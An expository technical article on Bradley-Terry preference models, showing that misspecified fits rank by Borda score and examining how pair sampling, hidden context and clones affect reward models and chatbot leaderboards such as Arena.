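If 55% of the results match, τ is 0.1 and the precision is 4.4, so the utilities have a standard deviation of about 0.48, in units where the noise in a comparison has a standard deviation of 1. The estimate for an unbeaten player then depends partly on how much the other players differ, which is relevant evidence.

This method needs some noise in the answers. In a round robin that follows a strict order, the best of any three players beats the other two, the worst loses to both, and the middle one wins one and loses one. Two thirds of these pairs of results match, so τ is 1/3, s is 1/2, and the estimated precision is zero. The penalty then vanishes, and the estimates are infinite again. Varin and Firth's adjustment for small samples adds one imaginary matching pair and one imaginary split pair per player. This keeps the precision above zero, but the imaginary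 results then set the scale. Cross-validation does no better, because a weaker penalty predicts every held-out game better as long as the fitted order is right. Glickman warns that cross-validation may be unstable when the data are highly separated, and suggests using expert judgement or an explicit prior instead.

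## What does the limit return when no utility function fits the answers?

A ridge penalty guarantees an estimate whether or not the BTL model is true. The model is *misspecified* when no utility function reproduces the true comparison probabilities. There are then no true utilities for the estimate to approach, but with unlimited comparisons of uniformly drawn pairs, it still ranks the alternatives by *Borda score*. The Borda score of a is how often a beats a randomly drawn alternative, computed as the average of p(a,b) over all b in A, with p(a,a) counted as 1/2. It is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who promoted an equivalent voting rule in the 18th century.

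### How the model becomes misspecified

Pooled answers from raters who differ can fail to fit the model even if the model describes each rater perfectly. Suppose half the raters have utilities of 4, 2 and 0 for a, b and c, and the other half choose at random, as the model predicts for someone with equal utilities. Over all raters, a beats b 69% of the time, b beats c 69% of the time, and a beats c 74% of the time. The log-odds are 0.80 for each neighbouring pair, so the model requires 1.60 for a against c, but the actual log-odds are 1.05.

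Pooling can also produce cycles. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three people ranking colours. Ana's order is red, blue, green; Bob's is green, red, blue; and Carla's is blue, green, red. Each of them is consistent, but two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red.

Mixing criteria has the same effect as mixing raters. In HH-RLHF, a public data set of chatbot comparisons, raters chose the more helpful response in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. A detailed answer to a dangerous question can win under the first criterion and lose under the second.

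Siththaranjan and colleagues group all these cases under the term *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects the answers but is not an input to the fitted utility function. It can be the rater's identity, the criterion, the day of the week or the random error in a judge's impressions. Let z stand for the hidden context and u(a,z) for the utility of a in that context. Once z is fixed, the alternative with the higher utility always wins, and ties are split evenly. The comparison probability p(a,b) is then the probability that a wins when z is drawn at random. Hidden context does not always make the BTL model false, because independent Gumbel errors in a judge's impressions produce the model exactly.

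### The Borda theorem

Suppose û minimises the population loss plus a ridge penalty with coefficient λ. Theorem 3.1 of Siththaranjan and colleagues shows that û(a) > û(b) exactly when a has a higher Borda score than b. This holds for every λ > 0, and for λ = 0 if the loss has a minimiser.

There is a short proof. With λ' = λn(n-1)/2, the penalised score equations for the population loss are

λ'û(a) + Σ_{c≠a} σ(û(a) - û(c)) = Σ_{c≠a} p(a,c).

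Now add 1/2 to both sides. On the left this is σ(û(a) - û(a)), and on the right it is p(a,a), so both sums now run over all of A. The right-hand side has become n times the Borda score of a. Define

h(x) = λ'x + Σ_{c in A} σ(x - û(c)).

The equation then becomes h(û(a)) = n × Borda(a), where h is strictly increasing and the same for every alternative. Alternatives with higher Borda scores therefore have higher utilities, and alternatives with equal scores have equal utilities.

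*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) uses the same argument without the penalty. It traces the underlying equation to Zermelo, Bradley and Terry, and Ford, who all assumed that the BTL model was true.

The original proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues has both inequality signs reversed in its last line. They assume that a has the higher Borda score but û(a) ≤ û(b), and define increasing functions f and g that are the derivatives for a and b. They show that g is greater than f everywhere, but then write 0 = f(û(a)) > g(û(a)) ≥ g(û(b)) = 0. The line should read 0 = f(û(a)) < g(û(a)) ≤ g(û(b)) = 0, which is still a contradiction, so the theorem holds.

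The Borda scores in the equation determine not only the order of the utilities but also their values, just as the win totals do for a sample with a given schedule. Ana, Bob and Carla's three colours all have a Borda score of 1/2, so the estimate gives them equal utilities. It would do the same for three colours that nobody could tell apart.

The theorem also shows that the BTL estimate still ranks the alternatives correctly if a single utility function governs all the answers but a strictly increasing curve other than the logistic function turns utility gaps into probabilities. An alternative with higher utility then has a better chance against every opponent and therefore a higher Borda score. The estimated utility gaps are still wrong. Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, learns the curve from the data along with the utilities. The learned curve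 can have flat stretches, where different utilities give the same probability, so Yamasaki recommends ranking by the fitted model's Borda scores instead of its utilities.

### A majority favourite in second place

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three alternatives in which the Borda order departs from what most raters want. The raters fall into three groups, with these utilities:

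| Share of raters | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average over all raters | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |

Only the 60% group prefers a to b or to c, so p(a,b) = p(a,c) = 0.6. Everyone but the 10% group prefers b to c, so p(b,c) = 0.9. No utility function fits these numbers. The odds are 1.5 to 1 for a over b and 9 to 1 for b over c, so the BTL model would require odds of 13.5 to 1 for a over c, which would make p(a,c) about 0.93 instead of 0.6.

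The Borda scores are

- a: (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 = 0.57
- b: (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9)/3 = 0.60
- c: (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.33

The estimate therefore ranks b first. Solving the score equations with û(c) set to zero gives utilities of about 1.03 for a and 1.17 for b.

| Pair | True probability | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| a over c | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| b over c | 0.90 | 0.76 |

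Alternative a is the first choice of 60% of raters, beats both rivals by a majority and has by far the highest average utility, yet its fitted utility is the second highest. If a and b had equal fitted utilities, both 1.10 above c's, each would have a fitted probability of 0.75 of beating c, which is 0.15 too high for a and 0.15 too low for b. The fitted probability of a beating b would be 0.50, which is 0.10 too low. Over its comparisons with b and c, a would have 0.05 more expected wins than actual ones, so lowering its fitted utility and raising b's would reduce the loss.

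The minimum loss is 0.605, only slightly below the 0.606 for the best utilities that rate a and b equally. On the pair a and b alone, the fitted model does worse than a coin toss, with a loss of 0.710 against 0.693. But a developer who trains a chatbot to maximise the fitted utility will still get b. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) uses the theorem above to describe reinforcement learning from human feedback as the *maximal Borda rule* when nothing keeps the chatbot close to its original behaviour. This rule always picks the alternative with the highest Borda score.

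### Borda scores and expected utility

The average in the last row of the first table is the *expected utility*, the mean of u(a,z) over the hidden context. If raters could report their utilities as numbers on a common scale, least-squares regression on those numbers would recover it. Comparisons show which alternative has the higher utility, but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda score of a is its average percentile, which is the share of alternatives that a beats in each context, counting ties as half, averaged over contexts. For the 60% group, a is the best of three alternatives, and its percentile would be the same if its utility were 4 or 1,000 instead of 10.

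Their Theorem 3.2 gives conditions under which the estimate ranks the alternatives by expected utility. The utility of each alternative is its expected utility plus a residual that depends on the context. The residuals must be independent and have the same distribution for every alternative, and small differences between them must be possible in both directions. Each p(a,b) is then the same increasing function of the gap in expected utility, so this is another case where the logistic curve is wrong but the estimated order is right. The residuals do not have the same distribution when raters disagree much more about some alternatives than others, as in the example, where the utility of a is 10 or 0 and the utility of c is 2 for everyone.

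No deterministic method can recover expected utility from comparisons in every case. Theorem 3.4 shows this with two alternatives, a and b. Let a have utility 0 for everyone. In one population, half the raters give b a utility of 3 and half give it -1, for an average of 1. In another, half give b a utility of 1 and half give it -3, for an average of -1. Exactly half the raters prefer b in both populations, so the data are identical. Any deterministic method therefore returns the same answer for both, and that answer is wrong for at least one of them.

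This argument assumes raters who never make mistakes. Mistakes can reveal intensity, because people confuse two alternatives more often when they care little about the difference. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, give each rater a separate BTL model, with utilities between 0 and 1 and a probability σ(β(u(a) - u(b))) of choosing a over b. A large β means few mistakes. They measure a method by its *distortion*, the highest average utility achievable divided by the average utility that the method delivers, in the worst possible population. With unlimited raters who each answer one question, every method has a distortion of at least

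(β/2) × (1 + exp(-β))/(1 - exp(-β)).

This minimum distortion is 1.08 at β = 1, 2.53 at β = 5 and 5.00 at β = 10. So at β = 5, there are populations in which no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the achievable average utility. The loss nearly vanishes for small β because the logistic function is almost straight near zero, so the average probability nearly determines the average utility gap. For large β, the distortion of the Borda rule is at least about β, roughly twice the minimum, and Gölz and colleagues prove an upper bound that grows as β². These are worst cases, and typical populations may lose much less.

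### The low-noise condition

One more modest standard for the estimate is whether its ranking agrees with as many answers as possible. If the majorities do not form a cycle, a ranking that meets this standard matches the majority on every pair. Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014) proved in *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data* that the BTL estimate converges to such a ranking under a *low-noise condition*, which requires that whenever a beats b more than half the time, a also has the higher Borda score.

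The result for uniform pairs follows from the Borda theorem, because the estimate follows the Borda order and the condition makes that order agree with every majority. The condition always holds when the BTL model is true, but it can also hold in many cases where the model is false. It fails in the example with three alternatives, because a beats b but has a lower Borda score. It would hold if a beat c more than 70% of the time instead of 60%. At 80%, for example, the Borda score of a would rise to 0.63 and the condition would hold, although the BTL model would still require 93%.

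Rajkumar and Agarwal found this surprising for a method derived from the BTL model. They give guarantees for two other algorithms, rank centrality and HodgeRank, only under a BTL-type condition.

An optimal ranking of this kind can still be wrong for its purpose. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three robot control policies (programs that choose a robot's actions), scored by the share of ten subgoals they complete. Two of the policies complete either all ten subgoals or none, and they succeed 30% and 70% of the time. The third is steady, scoring 0.8 or 0.9 with equal probability. The mean scores are 0.30, 0.70 and 0.85.

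Suppose the policy with the higher score on a task wins the comparison, with ties split evenly. The 70% policy beats the steady policy whenever it succeeds, which is 70% of the time. The steady policy and the 70% policy each beat the 30% policy 70% of the time. The Borda scores are 0.63 for the 70% policy, 0.50 for the steady policy and 0.37 for the 30% policy. With unlimited data, the BTL estimate therefore ranks the 70% policy above the policy with the best mean score.

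The low-noise condition holds here, so the ranking agrees with as many comparisons as any ranking can. But the comparisons leave out the margins, and the steady policy loses by 0.1 or 0.2 and wins by 0.8 or 0.9. In simulations, Badithela and colleagues added confidence intervals to the BTL estimate, and more data only increased the statistical confidence in the wrong order. They recommend ranking robots by their measured scores, and see more value in BTL for sports decided by wins and losses and for chatbots, whose quality nobody can measure precisely.

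### Experiments with hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theorem on synthetic data in which the alternatives are the numbers from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an alternative's utility is the number itself. From 0.8 upwards, it is either twice the number or zero, depending on a hidden coin toss, so the expected utility always equals the number. The Borda score rises to 0.9 as the alternatives approach 0.8, drops to 0.45 at 0.8 and reaches only 0.55 at 1. The alternative at 1 therefore has the highest expected utility but the same Borda score as the alternative at 0.45. The utilities estimated by ordinary preference learning followed the Borda scores closely and departed from the expected utilities.

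Their experiment on language models, also from 2023, used HH-RLHF. With the original labels, a reward model could predict the criterion from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke harmful answers. To hide the criterion, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the human raters, it agreed with them 63% of the time, about as often as researchers had agreed with raters in the original study.

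They then fine-tuned Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model, as a reward model on the helpfulness labels, the harmlessness labels or both. The test set had 187 pairs of responses, each with one safe and one harmful response to a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The jailbreak rate is the share of these pairs in which the reward model scored the harmful response higher. Helpfulness accuracy is the share of ordinary comparisons in which its scores matched the human choice of the more helpful response.

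| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The standard model trained on both sets of labels preferred the harmful response in 47 of the 187 pairs. Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute this to Borda aggregation, since a harmful response that is much more helpful can win enough comparisons to rank higher. The experiment shows that mixing the criteria matters, but it doesn't establish that the Borda rule is the cause, because averaging the two utilities could also have produced a rate between the two extremes. The theorem also assumes that every pair is compared an unlimited number of times, and the data are far from that.

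The last two rows come from the paper's proposed remedy, *distributional preference learning*, which estimates a range of possible utilities for each response instead of a single number. One version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced utility values. Training it on both sets of labels gave wider ranges, which is a sign of hidden context. The responses themselves explained 0.63 of the variation in utility for the helpfulness labels, 0.53 for the harmlessness labels and 0.41 for both. Scoring each response cautiously, by the bottom 1% of its range, penalises responses that the two criteria judge differently. This cut the jailbreak rate from 32.1% to 13.4% without reducing helpfulness accuracy. A second version, which fits a mean and a variance, cut the rate less, from 30.5% to 20.3%, and its accuracy fell by two points.

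### The dispute over Borda aggregation

The oldest complaint about rules of this kind is that they neglect minorities with strong preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grant and 20% gain 20 units. The average gain is 3.2 units, but 80% of the comparisons favour answers that omit it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

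A different voting rule would not help, because with only two alternatives any reasonable rule based on these comparisons picks what the 80% prefer. The developer would need different data, such as numerical ratings or the student's income as an input. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that maximising expected utility is also dangerous, because it can let whichever small group has the most extreme preferences decide the outcome.

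Other critics object that the Borda rule can overrule a majority. In an example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, two people rank red first, green second and blue last, and three people rank blue first, red second and green last. Red wins 7 of the pairwise comparisons, blue 6 and green 2. The BTL estimate puts red about 0.3 above blue, although three of the five people rank blue first. Removing green, which nobody ranks first, would make blue the winner.

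They instead propose a *maximal lottery*, a probability distribution over the alternatives whose random draws are preferred at least half the time to draws from any other distribution. If one alternative beats each of the others by a majority, the lottery always picks it. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that *Nash learning from human feedback*, which trains a chatbot to win comparisons against the strongest possible opponent, leads to a maximal lottery.

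Copies of Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter model, were trained on 2,048 simulated comparisons. Reinforcement learning with a BTL reward model produced a chatbot that almost always answered red, while the lottery method produced one that almost always answered blue. When green was left out of the data, both answered blue. When the preferences formed a cycle, as with Ana, Bob and Carla, the lottery method gave each colour about a third of the time, while the BTL method settled on green only by chance in training.

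Gölz and colleagues give another argument for maximal lotteries, which have the lowest distortion any method can achieve. Their advantage is larger when the chatbot has to stay close to a reference model, as it typically does in practice. The worst-case distortion of the BTL method then grows exponentially with β, while that of the lottery method remains about β/2.

But maximal lotteries use the same comparisons, so they also don't account for how strongly people prefer one option to another. They would still leave out the Pell Grant and choose the robot policy that succeeds 70% of the time over the steady one. Blue is also not clearly the better colour, since red gets 7 points and blue gets 6 if each person's first choice is worth 2 points, the second 1 and the last 0. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as a compromise that no group strongly opposes, but they also report the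 standard complaint that such compromises favour bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likewise describes the Borda rule as smoothing over sharp disagreement.

Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. In the example with three alternatives, the 60% group wants a to win, but b wins. If slightly more than a sixth of that group always chose c over b, against their real preference, p(b,c) would fall below 0.8 and a would take first place. Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that not only the Borda rule but every deterministic voting rule with at least three possible winners can reward misreporting, unless one voter dictates the result. The problem may matter little if raters don't know how others answer.

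Near-copies of an alternative are a more practical problem for chatbots, which can phrase one answer in many ways. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda rule is sensitive to such copies. If two copies of b are added to the same example, and raters are split evenly between b and its copies, the Borda score of a becomes 2.9/5 and that of b becomes 2.8/5. This moves a into first place even though no rater's preferences have changed.

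One argument for the Borda rule is that its result can be calculated from the comparison probabilities p(a,b). Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no other voting rule that gives points for each position in a voter's ranking has this property. Suppose one pair of voters has the rankings b, a, c and c, a, b, and another pair has the rankings a, b, c and c, b, a. All the comparison probabilities are 1/2 within each pair, but b gets a first-place vote only from the first pair, so a rule that counts first-place votes can't be calculated from these probabilities alone.

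The Borda rule also respects unanimity. If every rater has a consistent ranking and prefers a to b, then a does at least as well as b against every other alternative and beats b, so a has the higher score. This guarantee depends on each alternative having its own utility. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a proof by Ge and colleagues that when utilities must be a weighted sum of features, BTL estimation can rank a below b even if every rater prefers a.

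The rule also takes little computation, since counting wins is enough when every pair is equally likely to be compared. Shah and Wainwright (2018), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved that counting wins identifies the top alternatives with as few comparisons as any method needs, up to a constant factor, whatever the comparison probabilities are. Counting was also several orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods.

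Developers sometimes change the rule without meaning to. Many developers collect several answers per pair and keep only the majority's choice before fitting the model, according to Halpern and colleagues. This replaces the Borda rule with the *Copeland rule*, which ranks alternatives by how many rivals they beat by a majority. In the example with three alternatives, a beats both rivals and moves to the top. But the majority answers now follow a strict order, so the loss has no minimiser and the penalty determines the utility gaps.

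Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest training a classifier to predict p(a,b) directly and choosing the voting rule afterwards. For the three alternatives, the same classifier would give b under the Borda rule and a under the Copeland rule, so a developer could switch rules without collecting new answers.

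## Does it matter which pairs are compared?

The Borda theorem assumes that every pair is equally likely to come up. Few real schedules work that way. Baseball teams meet each rival in their own division more often than they meet any team outside it, and chatbot leaderboards show new models more often than old ones. Let π(a,b) be the probability that a question shows the pair a and b, so that these probabilities sum to 1 over all pairs. As the answers accumulate, the cross-entropy loss approaches the *weighted population loss*

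L(û) = Σ_pairs π(a,b) × [ -p(a,b) log σ(û(a) - û(b)) - p(b,a) log σ(û(b) - û(a)) ].

Uniform pair sampling is the case π(a,b) = 2/(n(n-1)). Setting the derivative for each utility to zero gives the weighted score equations:

Σ_{b≠a} π(a,b) [σ(û(a) - û(b)) - p(a,b)] = 0 for every a in A.

If the BTL model holds and chains of compared pairs link all the alternatives, the weights affect the precision of the estimate but not its limit. The loss is again an average entropy plus an average divergence, now weighted by π, so the earlier proof gives û(a) - û(b) = u(a) - u(b) for every compared pair. Adding these differences along a chain gives the difference between the alternatives at its ends. The limit is therefore u, up to a constant, whether a pair supplies half of the comparisons or one in a thousand.

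### A ranking that depends on the schedule

If the model is false, no utilities make every divergence zero. The minimiser then trades off errors on some pairs against errors on others, and errors on frequently compared pairs count more. In the previous section's example, where p(a,b) = p(a,c) = 0.6 and p(b,c) = 0.9, uniform sampling puts b first even though a beats both b and c more often than not.

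Suppose the pair (a,b) comes up t times as often as each of the other two pairs. The score equations for a and b are then

t[σ(û(a) - û(b)) - 0.6] + σ(û(a) - û(c)) - 0.6 = 0

t[σ(û(b) - û(a)) - 0.4] + σ(û(b) - û(c)) - 0.9 = 0.

If a and b tie, the fitted probability between them is 1/2, and both have the same fitted probability s of beating c. The first equation becomes s = 0.6 + 0.1t and the second s = 0.9 - 0.1t. Both hold only at t = 1.5, where s = 0.75. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows who leads at other values of t:

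t[2σ(û(a) - û(b)) - 1] + σ(û(a) - û(c)) - σ(û(b) - û(c)) = 0.2t - 0.3.

The left side is positive exactly when û(a) > û(b), so a ranks first when t is above 1.5 and b ranks first when t is below 1.5. The table sets û(c) to zero.

| Frequency of (a,b) relative to each other pair | û(a) | û(b) | Fitted probability that a beats b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 2.20 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.34 | 0.39 |
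| 1 | 1.03 | 1.17 | 0.46 |
| 1.5 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.19 | 1.01 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 1.27 | 0.94 | 0.58 |

Win rates explain the switch. Alternative a wins 60% of its comparisons for every t, because it is equally likely to beat b and c. Alternative b does well against c and badly against a. As t rises from 1 to 3, a larger share of b's comparisons are against a, so its win rate falls from 65% to 52.5%.

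The first row is the most misleading. If a and b are never compared, two utility gaps fit the two remaining pairs exactly, so the divergence is zero and the data contain no evidence that the model is false. But the fitted model gives a only a 14% chance of beating b, when the true probability is 60%.

### When a Borda order survives

In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) study public leaderboards that rank chatbots from users' votes. They prove that BTL and Borda give the same order when every pair receives the same number of votes, and warn that the two orders may differ otherwise.

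A version of it survives if the organiser picks both alternatives independently from one distribution μ, and redraws when they coincide. Then π(a,b) is proportional to μ(a)μ(b), and the factor μ(a) cancels from the score equation for a. Adding μ(a)/2 to both sides gives

Σ_b μ(b) σ(û(a) - û(b)) = Σ_b μ(b) p(a,b),

where the sums run over all of A. The left side is the same increasing function of û(a) for every alternative, so the earlier proof goes through. The estimate ranks alternatives by their chance of beating an opponent drawn from μ, which is a Borda score with some opponents counted more heavily. (With a ridge penalty, μ(a) no longer cancels, and the order can change.)

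An earlier version of the *Leaderboard Policy* of LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena, now Arena) shows how uneven μ can be. It gave a new model a sampling weight of 5 until the model had 3,000 votes, most models in the top ten a weight of 3, and other models a weight of 1. Suppose a and b have weight 3, c has weight 1, and the frequency of each pair is proportional to the product of its models' weights. Then (a,b) is compared three times as often as (a,c) or (b,c), and an uncorrected fit ranks a first instead of b.

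### Preferences near indifference

Leading chatbots are closely matched. Hays and colleagues report that Arena's top model beat the 20th-ranked one 58% of the time, a utility gap of only 0.32. Near zero the logistic function is almost a straight line, σ(x) ≈ 1/2 + x/4. Write ℓ(a,b) for the log-odds of p(a,b). Putting the straight line into the weighted score equations gives

Σ_{b≠a} π(a,b) [ℓ(a,b) - (û(a) - û(b))] = 0,

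which is the condition for minimising

Σ_pairs π(a,b) [ℓ(a,b) - (û(a) - û(b))]².

The limit is therefore close to a weighted least-squares fit of utility gaps to log-odds, also called a *projection*. Xing proves that the error shrinks like the cube of the largest log-odds. Under uniform sampling, the projection sets the utility of a to the average of ℓ(a,b) over all b in A, with ℓ(a,a) = 0.

Xing gives an example in which the best response ranks second. Three responses a, b and c have values 2, 1 and 0 to a rater who deliberates fully, but real raters notice some differences more easily than others. The log-odds are ε for a over b, ε for a over c and 5ε for b over c, where ε is small, so a majority prefers the better response in every pair. With equal weights and û(c) = 0, the projection gives a utility of 8ε/3 to a and 10ε/3 to b, which puts b first. For small ε, b stays ahead until a and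 b are compared twice as often as each of the other pairs. Xing reports that the exact solution gives the same ranking at ε = 0.4, where the comparison probabilities are 0.60, 0.60 and 0.88, almost the same as in the example above.

Xing shows that when all the compared pairs form one connected network, the BTL model fits exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle. When they don't, the smallest achievable divergence is about one eighth of the weighted average of the squared errors in the log-odds.

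Xing applied this test to votes from Chatbot Arena, keeping 32 language models and the 74 pairs with at least 100 non-tied votes. Cyclic patterns made up 4.2% of the weighted sum of squared log-odds. In simulations where the BTL model was true, sampling noise alone produced 2.5% on average and exceeded 3.5% one time in twenty. So the BTL model is false for the pooled votes, though the evidence is weaker when ties count as half a win for each side. The misfit is small, about 0.0013 bits per comparison after allowing for noise, compared with one bit for a coin toss. Changing the weights would probably change most scores very little, but even a small change can reorder closely matched language models.

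### Undoing the sampling frequencies

An analyst who wants the uniform limit from uneven data can divide each answer's loss by the probability of drawing its pair. A pair that supplies a share π(a,b) of the answers then has its cross-entropy weighted by π(a,b) × 1/π(a,b) = 1, like every other pair. With t = 3, about 600 of 1,000 comparisons are between a and b, and about 200 are for each of the other two pairs. The weighting makes each answer about a and b count a third as much as any other answer, which puts b back in first place.

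Rajkumar and Agarwal reach the same limit by fitting the model to win fractions. Their likelihood uses one number per pair, the fraction f(a,b), so a pair with 600 answers counts no more than a pair with 200. This method doesn't require knowing the sampling probabilities. Both corrections make the estimates less precise because they give a few answers about a rarely compared pair a large influence. Neither can supply data for a pair that is never compared.

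Discarding ties can make the weights unequal again. In the mathematics competitions of Hariri and colleagues, every pair of models is compared equally often. If a tie counts as half a win, a model's average score against a rival is 1/2 plus half the difference between their accuracies, so the Borda order, and therefore the BTL order, is the order of accuracy. If the analyst drops ties instead, two models that solve mostly the same questions have few comparisons left, and the BTL order can differ from the order of accuracy.

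Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, separate the choice of score from the selection of pairs. They first define the score as a function of the comparison probabilities, such as the Borda score or the unweighted projection of the log-odds. They then estimate how likely each pair was to be selected for each prompt, and use these selection probabilities only to correct the estimate of the score. Their method requires that every pair has some chance of selection on every prompt, and that nothing other than the prompt affects both the selection and the answers.

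The analyst still has to choose the target. If p(b,c) were 0.78 in the running example, with the other two probabilities still 0.6, the Borda scores would rank a first and the projection would rank b first. The projection gives lopsided pairs more influence than the Borda scores do, because log-odds grow faster than probabilities as a preference approaches certainty.

### How Arena weights its votes

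According to *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy last updated in April 2026, Arena typically samples public models uniformly but samples new or leading ones more often. Arena says there that reweighting keeps the scores "unbiased" whatever the sampling probabilities. If the BTL model were true, the scores would converge to the correct values without reweighting. Since the model is false, "unbiased" can only mean that they converge to the scores that uniform sampling would give.

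Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, describe the method that the platform's developers published in 2024. It favours pairs whose votes should most reduce uncertainty, and weights each vote by the inverse of the probability of choosing its pair. Arena's own descriptions are less specific. The announcement of LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind the leaderboard, mentions fair treatment of models with fewer battles, and Arena elsewhere mentions "non-uniform model sampling". Giving every model the same number of votes does not ensure that every pair gets the same number. If a is mostly compared with b, and c with d, all four models can have the same number of votes while the pairs (a,c) and (b,d) have hardly any.

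Some pairs have no votes to reweight. Arena's policy requires at least one public model in every battle, so two unreleased models are never compared. A retired model is also never compared with any model released after it was retired.

Reweighting pairs also doesn't change the mix of prompts. Since p(a,b) is an average over prompts, a different mix can change it. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, votes from battles inside ordinary chat sessions began to count in May 2026. These sessions have longer and harder prompts and more coding. Arena added terms to the BTL fit for two new biases, one towards the model on the left and one towards models from the same company as the model that answered earlier in the conversation. These terms don't correct for the change in prompts.

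Haghtalab and colleagues also give a case that no weighting of the pairs can fix. Suppose 60% of users rank six chatbots in the order a, b, c, d, e, f, and 40% rank them in reverse. The BTL model puts f last, although 40% of users like it best. A different population, in which everyone's favourite is a, b or c, produces the same comparison probabilities. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore ask each user for several comparisons, and build a ranking in which no large group prefers a lower-ranked chatbot to all those near the top.

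### Copies of an alternative

Entering copies of an alternative changes the weights too. Suppose b enters as k identical copies, and raters split evenly between any two of them. All copies receive the same utility, so comparisons among them don't affect the fit. The fit is therefore the same as in the original problem with every pair that includes b counted k times. If the BTL model is true, copies make no difference in the limit. In the running example, two copies of b make the utilities of a and b equal, and three put a ahead. Three copies of a also put a ahead, because b is then compared more often with a, its stronger opponent.

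Halpern and colleagues call a method *robust to approximate clones* if, when someone adds a response close enough to an existing one, the two receive nearly equal rewards and the rewards of all the old responses barely change. Standard BTL estimation does not meet this definition. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) fixes this by weighting each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. Near-copies divide a region between them, so each gets a smaller weight.

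With three exact copies of b, each copy would have a third of b's weight. If a pair's weight is the product of its members' weights, the score equations reduce to the original ones, and the estimates return to 1.03 for a and 1.17 for b. The proof for approximate copies requires that a small change in a response cause only a proportionally small change in the comparison probabilities. This is a strong assumption for text, because two medical answers can differ by one digit in a dose, and an informed rater would strongly prefer the correct one.

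Hays and colleagues found that copies also help for a separate reason, even when the BTL model is true. Each copy collects its own votes, so a company that enters two gets two chances at a lucky score. If ten companies each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of first place. If one of them enters five copies instead, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%. Hays and colleagues prove that, with enough models and votes, an extra copy helps whenever a model has a real chance, but no certainty, of winning a ranking that matters to its producer.

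They also simulated votes, treating Arena's published scores from January 2026 as the true scores. Some models rose seven or more places with one extra copy. The gains were largest in categories such as coding, where pairs averaged fewer than 30 votes. This advantage disappears with unlimited votes.

Under their remedy, each company ranks its own models in advance, and no model may score higher than one its company ranked above it. If a company submits two copies of a model, its best score is always that of the copy it ranked first, so the second copy gives it no extra chance of a high score. In the simulations, the gain from copying fell to almost zero. A company that ranks its models wrongly can distort the results even with unlimited votes, so one variant applies the rule only where the confidence intervals of the scores overlap.

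### Uniform sampling over all possible texts

For a reward model, the alternatives are all the texts a chatbot might write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^470 texts of 100 tokens, and nearly all are gibberish. If pairs were sampled uniformly, a response's Borda score would be its chance of beating gibberish. Almost every sensible answer would score close to 1, so the scores would barely reflect the differences that matter to users.

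Procaccia and colleagues use weights that spread influence evenly over a space of responses instead of over a list. The result then depends on how the developer measures distance between texts and which texts the space includes.

In practice, developers usually draw both responses from a chatbot. If the draws are independent, μ is the chatbot's output distribution, and the limit ranks responses by their chance of beating a random response from the chatbot. Weighting each comparison by the inverse of its probability could in principle remove this dependence on μ. But the probabilities of two long texts can differ by many orders of magnitude, so a few comparisons of improbable texts would dominate the fit.

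The dependence on μ matters when developers collect new comparisons as training proceeds. Suppose a, b and c are three kinds of answer, with the same comparison probabilities as before. If a chatbot writes c 60% of the time and a and b 20% each, the weighted Borda scores are 0.58 for a and 0.72 for b. The developer trains the chatbot towards b, until it writes b 60% of the time and a and c 20% each. On new comparisons, a still scores 0.58 but b scores only 0.56, so a new reward model would rank a first, although no rater's preferences have changed.

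## How many comparisons bring the estimate near its limit?

With finite data, the estimate differs from its limit because of sampling error. The size of this error depends on how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. If a small change in a utility makes the observed answers much less probable, the data determine that utility precisely. The *Fisher information* measures this curvature as the expected second derivative of the negative log-likelihood at the true utilities.

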